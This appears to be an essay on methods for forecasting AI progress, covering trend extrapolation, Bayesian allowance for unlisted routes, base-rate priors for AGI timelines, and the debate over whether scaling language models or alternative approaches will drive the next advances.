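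Measuring a jump by the years of usual progress it equals makes jumps look larger in slow-moving fields. Explosives had improved so slowly that a century's progress was small. In solar power, a century of progress at 10% a year would cut the price by a factor of about 22,000. A fast-moving technology is more likely to surprise people by speeding up, as wind power did, than by jumping a century ahead at once.

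By this measure, the 2012 ImageNet result was a small jump, though the two earlier contests are hardly enough to establish a trend. Their winning error rates were about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, so a straight line gave about 23% for 2012. The neural network's 15.3% was only three or four years ahead of that line. Farmer and Lafond's formula can't be used here, because s can't be estimated from a single yearly change.

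### Which curve to follow in 2010

Someone who wanted to extrapolate AI progress in 2010 had one long, steady curve to work from, the price of computing, which Moravec had relied on for decades. But it didn't show what anyone could build with that computing.

The curves for what programs could do were less helpful. Steady improvement in computer chess was no guide to progress in language. Error rates in recognising conversational speech had barely moved for about ten years, so anyone extending that curve would have predicted stagnation. Then in 2011 researchers at Microsoft used a deep neural network to cut the errors on a standard test by about a third.

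The most useful curves were Banko and Brill's and Google's, which plotted accuracy against the amount of data. Both were still rising, but each covered a single task and used methods other than deep networks. A careful forecaster could have used them to expect higher accuracy from larger datasets, but nothing in them suggested that one model would learn many tasks.

Nobody had yet plotted the growth in compute used to train AI systems, and extrapolating from it would have misled forecasters anyway. Epoch AI later reconstructed the figures and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the old rate gives a 64-fold increase and the new one about a millionfold, so no forecast range based on the earlier trend would have come close. Chips kept getting cheaper, but most of the difference came from people deciding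 to spend far more on training.

Energy modellers made a similar mistake. According to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, traditional models underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost. Each error made the other worse, because lower prices attract buyers and the extra production lowers prices again. Albright advises forecasters to look for such loops, in which falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going. Graphics chips were a good example in 2010, since a student could buy one and train a network at home.

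A forecaster who spotted the loop would still not have known which curve to draw. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, equally defensible assumptions about who learns from whom produce very different cost forecasts, even with the same rate of learning. In 2010, a forecaster could reasonably expect slow progress and still give some probability to neural networks continuing to improve with data and computing on many tasks. There was no curve for that possibility until 2017, when Hestness and his colleagues measured several tasks together.

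## Allowing for routes that nobody has listed

A forecaster with no curve to extrapolate can still reserve some probability for routes missing from the list, usually by adding a catch-all option such as "none of the above". This option is easy to add but hard to use, because it doesn't describe any particular route, so the forecaster can't derive predictions from it to check against the evidence.

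### Why Bayes' rule struggles with "none of the above"

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities with new evidence, works only if the listed hypotheses cover every possibility. The statistician George Barnard objected in a 1962 discussion that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. A statistics website republished the discussion as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

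The catch-all, C, is the claim that every listed hypothesis is false. If the listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ exclude one another, then P(C) = 1 − P(H₁) − … − P(Hₙ), so the total comes to 1 again. After some evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | E) = cx / (cx + (1 − c)L)

Here c is the probability of C before the evidence, L is the probability of E if one of the listed hypotheses is true, and x is the probability of E if none of them is. A forecaster can calculate L from what the listed hypotheses predict, but cannot calculate x, because nobody knows what the missing hypotheses predict.

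*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests are positive. This result is over three million times as likely in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, but it is very unlikely in either, and she begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

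Suppose she had started with even odds on the two kinds of kitchen and reserved 1% for "something else". If the missing explanation makes five positives certain, as contaminated strips would, the 1% rises to 98%. If it makes every pattern of results equally likely, the 1% rises to 66%. If it gives five positives a chance of one in 10,000, the 1% falls to 0.6%. The final probability depends almost entirely on x, the chance of five positives under the missing explanation, which she would have had to guess.

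The philosopher Abner Shimony therefore proposed in 1970 to include the catch-all but give it no number. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop two versions of this idea. In one, the unknown quantities stay in the formulas as symbols, and in the other, every probability is conditional on the list containing the truth. Either way, the inspector can still compare a careless kitchen with a careful one, because the unknowns cancel out of the ratio, but she can't say how probable either is. A forecaster in her position could say that scaling is twice as likely to succeed as brain simulation, but not how likely it is that anything will succeed.

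Another philosopher, John Earman, described the catch-all as a well from which each new theory draws its initial probability. He found this unsatisfactory, partly because later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities.

Replacing the catch-all with the few most plausible rivals one can name may leave out a rival that the evidence later favours. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) points out that this shortcut assumes anyone who can estimate the catch-all's probability in this way can also estimate how well the catch-all predicts the evidence. The inspector's case shows how that assumption can fail. Contaminated strips might have seemed too unlikely to list, yet after five positives they are the leading explanation.

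Forecasters still need to give unlisted routes a probability. The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can grasp "all other ways the world might be", but they think people can reason about a rough placeholder for things they suspect they have missed. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without knowing whether it would be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. "An AI method missing from my list" is vaguer, but only by degree.

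### When the allowance raises a forecast and when it lowers it

Suppose any one of three routes would be enough to reach a goal, and their chances of success are 30%, 10% and 5%. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95), or 40%. An unlisted fourth route with a 10% chance raises this to 46%.

Now suppose there is only one route and it needs five conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. If these are independent too, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An unlisted sixth condition with an 80% chance of holding lowers it to 47%.

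Independence is a strong assumption, since a shortage of chips or money could stop several routes at once. The table shows how much the answers could change if the routes are not independent.

| Forecast | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three routes | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| With an unlisted fourth route | 46% | 30% | 55% |
| All of five conditions | 59% | 50% | 90% |
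| With an unlisted sixth condition | 47% | 30% | 80% |

An extra route can't make success less likely, and an extra condition can't make it more likely. How much the probability changes depends on how the routes or conditions are related.

Most real forecasts omit both routes and conditions. If the goal requires one of the three routes and all five conditions, the chance of success is 24%. Adding both the unlisted route and the unlisted condition brings it to 22%. Adding only the route would raise the forecast to 27%, and adding only the condition would lower it to 19%.

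The effect of a route that nobody has listed also depends on how the question is worded. Such a route makes it more likely that somebody will reach the goal, but less likely that scaling will reach it first.

A forecaster who averages over rival theories may not know whether a missing theory would raise or lower the average. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, estimate how likely AI systems are to be conscious by weighting the results from 13 theories and perspectives, and they acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Adding a missing theory can't move such an average by more than the weight that theory is given. If the listed theories averaged 10% and a missing theory should have a tenth of the weight, the total could be anywhere from 9% to 19%.

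Unlisted side effects can also reverse a decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policy-maker who is considering cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The policy-maker might favour the plan under every listed outcome and still refuse for fear of unlisted ones. Putting numbers on that fear lets other people dispute it. If the listed outcomes together have a 90% chance and average 10 points better than doing nothing, refusing is justified only if the unlisted ones average more than 90 points worse than doing nothing.

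### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians have a method for a similar problem. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, wanted to estimate the chance that the next observation would be of a kind they had never seen. Their answer, which Good published in 1953, is approximately

N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. To see why, take each observation out in turn and check whether the others include its kind. They fail to do so only for the kinds seen once, so N₁/N is the share of past observations that would have come as a surprise.

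Suppose a historian lists 40 important advances in AI and sorts them by route. If four of the routes appear only once, the estimated chance that the next advance will come from a new route is 10%. But if the historian splits "neural networks" into a dozen designs, twelve routes might appear only once, and the estimate would rise to 30%. The formula also assumes that advances are independent draws from an unchanging source, but one success attracts money and people to the same route, so the next few advances tend to come from it too. And the 10% is the chance that the next advance uses a new route, not the chance that a new route reaches a particular goal.

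The method may work better on experts' lists. Suppose 20 experts, working separately, each name five promising routes, and eight of the 100 answers are routes that only one person named. About 8% of further answers should then be new, so asking more people is probably worthwhile. The method estimates what experts know but have not yet said, so it can't detect a route that nobody has thought of.

Forecasters can also use their own records to decide how much probability to give the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which that probability depends on how often a person's awareness has proved incomplete before. If something absent from a forecaster's notes decided six of the last 40 questions, 15% would be a reasonable starting point for similar questions. Finding enough similar questions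 is difficult, since a record on elections is a poor guide to surprises in AI.

### Starting from years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI, but nothing about how the research was going. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year as one attempt, 64 years of failure give AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving in the 16 years to 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

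Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, p. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/p)

and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is k / (n + 1/p + k − 1). With p at 1/300, n at 64 and k at 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

A low starting probability makes past failure less informative. Someone who gave the first year a 1-in-2 chance should cut this to 1 in 12 after ten failures, but someone who began at 1 in 50 should only go down to 1 in 60. The formula also fixes how fast the estimate falls, regardless of how sure the forecaster was of the starting figure. By Davidson's calculations, it lowers 1 in 100 to 1 in 150 after 50 failures. A forecaster who was very sure of the 1 in 100 might still be at 1 in 105, and one who was very unsure of it might be at 1 in 600.

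Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with several reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble it in some way. The last column shows the formula's results for the first-year chances he derived.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
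| Inventions that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

He considered the ambitious technologies most relevant. He had listed 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years, but that list leaves out the fields that failed. He had the best data on the conjectures but thought them the least relevant. The figure for conjectures also describes a period when people did nearly all the mathematics, so it stopped being a good guide in 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open problems.

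The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate was 4% when he counted each calendar year as one attempt. It rose to 8% when he counted growth in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% when he counted growth in computing, because both were increasing quickly. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejected the whole approach, arguing that no clear-cut "first trial" exists. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and he described many of his inputs as highly subjective.

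The method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AGI is. That is a serious omission when forecasting AGI itself in 2026, but it doesn't matter for an unlisted route, because nobody can have evidence of progress on a route they can't name. The formula is therefore better suited to estimating the probability of a catch-all category than to Davidson's intended purpose.

Suppose the field has worked towards some goal for 70 years, and no route from outside the experts' lists has reached it. With p at 1/100, the chance that one will reach it in the next ten years is 10/179, or 5.6%. Combining this with the three listed routes above raises the forecast from 40% to 43%. With p at 1/1,000 the forecast is 41%, and with p at 1/20 it is 46%. A fiftyfold disagreement about p moves the forecast by only about five percentage points, less than many disagreements about the listed routes would.

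Even these figures may be too high for the near future, because somebody has to think of a new route, try it and develop it before it can succeed. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction took nine years to become a working reactor, and three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3. Davidson also examined models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances in the early years, but came within a factor of two of the simple formula after a few decades. The allowance for a route that nobody has thought of should therefore be close to zero for next year and grow for later dates.

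### Revising the list when a new route appears

Sooner or later somebody names a route that was missing, and the forecaster has to give it some probability. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed taking that probability from the old possibilities in proportion to how probable each one was, so that the ratios among them stay the same. Ordinary Bayesian learning works in the opposite direction, ruling possibilities out and sharing their probability among the rest.

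If a forecaster gives neural networks 60% and hand-written rules 40%, then decides a new route should get 10%, shrinking the other two in proportion leaves them at 54% and 36%. Neural networks are still one and a half times as likely as rules. A forecaster who keeps a catch-all for unlisted routes can take the 10% from there instead, which leaves the listed routes and their ratios unchanged. But a catch-all of 15% would then have only 5% left for the next discovery, so the forecaster has to decide whether to refill it.

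In a 2010 working paper, Karni and Vierø mention the first nuclear chain reaction as an example of growing awareness. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and physicists had found a new way to produce them. The rule seems natural in such cases, since learning that a reactor is possible gives no obvious reason to prefer coal to oil.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, not that they are just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had never thought of. This should make an affair less likely compared with ordinary friendship, so it would be unreasonable to keep the old ratio between their probabilities.

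A defender of the rule can say that you first add the party to your list, keeping the ratios, and then learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson answer that no separate event happens at the second stage for you to learn from. They accept that the rule holds when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the theory in another way, by letting a discovery rule out some of the old possibilities.

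New AI methods usually change how promising the old ones look. The transformer, for example, was a reason to think better of neural networks in general, but not of hand-written rules. A forecaster who cut the probability of both in proportion would have lowered it for neural networks when it should have gone up. The rule is a sensible default when a new route is unrelated to the others. Otherwise, the forecaster should first ask which of the old routes the discovery helps or hurts.

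### Forecasting the result apart from the route

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by extending the trend in a result, such as a benchmark score, without asking how it will come about. The trend already includes the effects of past methods that nobody had listed beforehand, and extending it assumes that similar discoveries will continue at about the same rate. Adding a catch-all for unlisted methods would therefore count them twice. The catch-all belongs in a forecast built from named causes, such as Cotra's biological anchors. The trend forecast may be wrong if discoveries speed up or run out.

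Combining both kinds of forecast gives some protection if they tend to fail for different reasons. If a trend gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2030 and a mechanism model gives it 30%, equal weights produce 50%. But if the trend points to 2030 and the mechanism model to 2050, averaging the dates gives 2040, which neither forecast supports, so it is better to keep both dates and assign a probability to each. Both forecasts may still depend on the same unstated assumption, such as continued investment.

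RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends organised disagreement over consensus, so that decision-makers can see whether experts differ about facts, models or values. This advice doesn't come from a test, but other evidence supports it. In Gettys's experiments, four people's separate lists were more complete than the list they produced by talking. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts' forecast of training costs reportedly got worse after they discussed it with superforecasters. A panel should therefore record each member's routes and probabilities before discussion begins, and keep that record. Appointing a dissenter may also help, though a person assigned to think of objections can make remote ones seem likely.

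Forecasters learn much more from a miss if they wrote down their reasons. Steinhardt could estimate how much of the improvement on MATH he had failed to anticipate only because he had listed the ways it might happen. Without such a list, forecasters can't tell whether they omitted a route or underestimated one. The RAND report also suggests deciding in advance which events should prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers work only for surprises that show up in something people already measure.

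### What AI forecasters can and can't add

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

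These questions name the possible outcomes in advance, so a high score is no evidence that a system would have thought of an outcome the question left out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Questions about research routes often take this form, such as how soon a method would reach a goal if someone funded its development. Specialists told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement but that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

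AI forecasters, like people, have also tended to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did so in September. The forecasters had already considered that possibility, so a catch-all for unlisted routes would not have helped.

The machines' clearest advantage is that they can judge far more cases than a person can. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a computer can work through all of them for a modest fee. It can also write hundreds of lists of possible routes. But copies of one model have learned from the same text and will tend to leave out the same things. Turing and Good's formula, applied to their answers, could therefore suggest that a list was nearly complete when it only covered the routes the model tends to produce. A better test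 would be to train a model only on text from before a known surprise, such as the copper-oxide superconductors of 1986, and see whether it named the route without a hint.

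## Whether the next advance will come by another route

In the 1990s only a minority of researchers favored neural networks, and they complained that the rest of the field ignored them. Scaled language models now get most of the money and effort, although three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI. Some of the best-known critics helped build the technology, and they disagree about what it lacks.

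### What the critics think is missing

LeCun left Meta in 2025 to build world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. He considers language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In Seoul in October, he said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

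Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's alternative, a design called JEPA. JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, rather than words or pixels, so it can ignore details that don't matter. On command, a robot using one version moved objects it had never seen before.

Language models may already contain world models of a kind. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board, but its internal activity came to represent the board anyway. But a transformer that predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly had an internal map full of impossible routes.

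Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often quote, but he thinks language models depend too much on text written by people. He wants machines to learn by acting and observing the consequences. David Silver, his former student, led the work on AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program without studying any human games. Silver hopes his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, will reach superintelligence in the same way. Chess suits this method unusually well, though, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won.

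Steven Byrnes, who studies how to build AI that learns the way the brain does, stresses that people never stop learning. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer releases it. Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people can't fix this, because a network with fixed parameters would have to simulate all the changes that years of learning make in a brain. One reply is that developers could keep updating a released model but see little reason to, since each customer would need a separate copy and a better model comes out every few months.

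Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. A calculator multiplies any two numbers correctly because it follows a rule, while a network generalises from examples. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a network that trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still made mistakes in long multiplications. He concluded that no amount of data would make such models truly understand multiplication.

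Sutskever, who helped create the winning ImageNet network in 2012, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he expects more data and compute to keep helping but not to produce another leap like the past decade's. He thinks a basic problem is that models generalise far worse than people do.

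These explanations can't all be the main one, but something could still be missing even if the critics have misidentified it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed.

### Ord's calculation

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more quantitative case in October 2025. Reasoning models had improved through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training described earlier, and through longer reasoning before each answer. Ord compared the two using OpenAI's published charts. On a mathematics competition for high-school students, using 100 times as much compute to answer typically raised a model's score from 20% to 80%. Achieving the same rise through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training compute.

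He then estimated what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next:

| Use of compute | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| Training on text | 100 times |
| Longer answers | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

The first figure is the approximate increase between earlier generations. The second comes from other researchers' estimates of how far longer answers can substitute for training. The third has twice as many orders of magnitude as the second.

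Increasing reinforcement learning had seemed cheap because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much compute as training on text, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their training costs, and that they could not afford another such increase. They could still let models reason for longer, but that costs money every time someone uses the model.

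The calculation rests on a few charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis, and mostly on one kind of test. It also describes what more compute achieves with existing methods, so a more efficient method would change the result. Ord concluded that advanced AI would take longer to arrive, but there was little sign of a slowdown in the following year. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. In October OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the papers' ideas could do all sorts of new things with them.

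Ord had expected longer reasoning to keep improving results, and the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours. The year's progress therefore counts against his forecast of a delay more than against his exchange rates.

### What still counts as scaling

Reasoning models don't fit the definition of scaling well, because developers added a new training goal and a new way of using the finished model. Even the phrase "more data" has become misleading. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. The study found that data explained more of the progress in training on text than design did, but the data improved mainly through better filtering and machine-generated text.

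If scaling is defined to include every technique that keeps progress going, it can never fail. Critics can do the opposite by treating every added technique as proof that scaling was not enough. Both sides have used mathematics to support their case in this way. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a program that checks proofs by explicit rules. Lean draws on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and biology and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which did not lead to much outside chess.

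Marcus has a point about the library, and Lean is the sort of symbolic tool he has long recommended. But a proof checker only rejects bad steps, and something still has to suggest good ones. His 2023 article would not have led a reader to expect a language model to suggest many of them. It is also unclear how much Lean contributed. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had not revealed whether Lean checked finished proofs or helped search for them.

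Training a model with the methods of 2022 and the computing power of 2026 would separate the effect of more computing power from the effect of newer methods. Nobody has published such a test. Forecasters can avoid part of the argument by asking whether a descendant of today's language models will reach a goal, rather than whether "scaling" will, because the first question is easier to judge afterwards.

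### How soon a new route could arrive

People often infer that if AGI needs a new approach, it must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T years have passed since the last great advance, the chance of another within t years is

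t / (T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally important advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. If modern deep learning dates to 2010, the chance of an advance as important as that reaches 25% in about five years. Even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should therefore take seriously the possibility of AGI by the early 2030s.

Alexander also expects a new method to develop faster than the transformer did. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to build larger and larger models. Now they have the computers. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk money on anything else, but if progress stopped, they would try all the alternatives at once. He therefore thinks the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for someone who believes a different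 method will eventually take over.

The 25% estimate is less reliable than it looks. Davidson's formula for repeated failures gives the same figure only if we assume that an advance as great as the transformer was certain to arrive in the first year. If we assume a first-year chance of 10% instead, the formula gives a 14% chance over the next three years. The next great advance also might not be the one that is needed. For example, a much better way to generate video would not necessarily enable a model to keep learning.

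A shortage of data may also slow a new method, even if the computers exist. World models need recordings of ordinary activities, which are much scarcer than text. Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. The head of one such company, Odyssey, compares today's general world models to GPT-2. A method that doesn't suit existing chips would face a further delay.

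Alexander's main point holds despite these objections. Needing a new route is a reason to be uncertain about when the next advance will come, but it doesn't justify confidence that it will come late. Byrnes believes a new route is needed, yet this doesn't reassure him. In 2018 hardly anyone would have expected an obscure kind of language model to pass most written exams within seven years, and he thinks a brain-like method could advance as quickly.

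### Two readings of the same year

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, now expects advanced AI sooner than he did recently. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026).

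Progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He accepts Ord's observation that there is little evidence of AI asking profound new questions in mathematics, but thinks this matters less in AI research. A laboratory mainly needs to know whether a change improves a model, and it can measure that without a theory of why. Patel adds that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already knew about attention. A machine that kept combining known ideas might find the next design the same way.

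Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil has seen the same mathematical results. He doubts that AI can improve itself rapidly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. An earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as on more powerful engines.

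The disagreement is therefore about what limits AI research. If the limit is ideas, machines that produce thousands of them should speed up research enormously. Branwen's account of the 1990s suggests that the limit could instead be the computing power needed to test ideas. METR, however, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That shows AI can speed up research while the supply of chips is growing, but Erdil's doubt is about what happens when the supply isn't growing.

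### Whether money hides the alternatives

The shortage of money that once held back neural networks could now be holding back rival approaches. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming into use that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

However, the rivals have substantial funding. The first figure below comes from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and the rest come from Transformer.

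| Company | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | mostly secret | $7 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | world models | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | learning from experience | over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | world models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | neurosymbolic | $13.5 million |

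Together they have raised more than $10 billion, whereas Szilard could not raise £2,000. Sutskever's company also has access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin hardware (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs.

Most of this money went to people who were already famous. It shows that investors will fund an alternative when a famous scientist proposes it, but it is little evidence of whether they would fund an unknown researcher with a strange idea. The neurosymbolic company in the table received about a thousandth of the total. If the neurosymbolic approach produces nothing in the next few years, that will be weak evidence against it, because so few people will have tried it.

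*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in which a small model apparently formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The result is interesting, but hand-built programs also beat neural networks in small experiments for decades. The evidence for the new method would be stronger if its errors fell faster than a language model's over several increases in size, on tasks that neither side had chosen to suit itself.

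A fair comparison also requires trying the existing method on the same problem. Unreasonable Labs says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got something similar, though neither was an expert. Scientists had already published papers on such structures for decades.

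Patel suggests tests that don't depend on the method, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Driving is another possible test. The Transformer article's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. If a rival to language models learned from a few hundred hours of driving, that would be good evidence that language models lack something. If an ordinary language model did it first, critics would have to identify a different shortcoming.

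### Forecasts about politics and money

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) warns people who were right about scaling against trusting their judgement on everything else about AI. Its example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, and was mostly wrong about both. *AI 2027* was later wrong about China pooling its AI projects.

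Two works that share an author are a small sample, and Nardo's division between technical and political predictions is informal. The explanation is still plausible, because Kokotajlo could estimate the size of a training run by extending a curve, but no such curve shows how voters will react to job losses or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the chip supply.

Forecasts about research routes have the same weakness, because each route needs funding. A fall in investment could stop language models from growing before they reach any technical limit, and could also close the start-ups working on alternatives.
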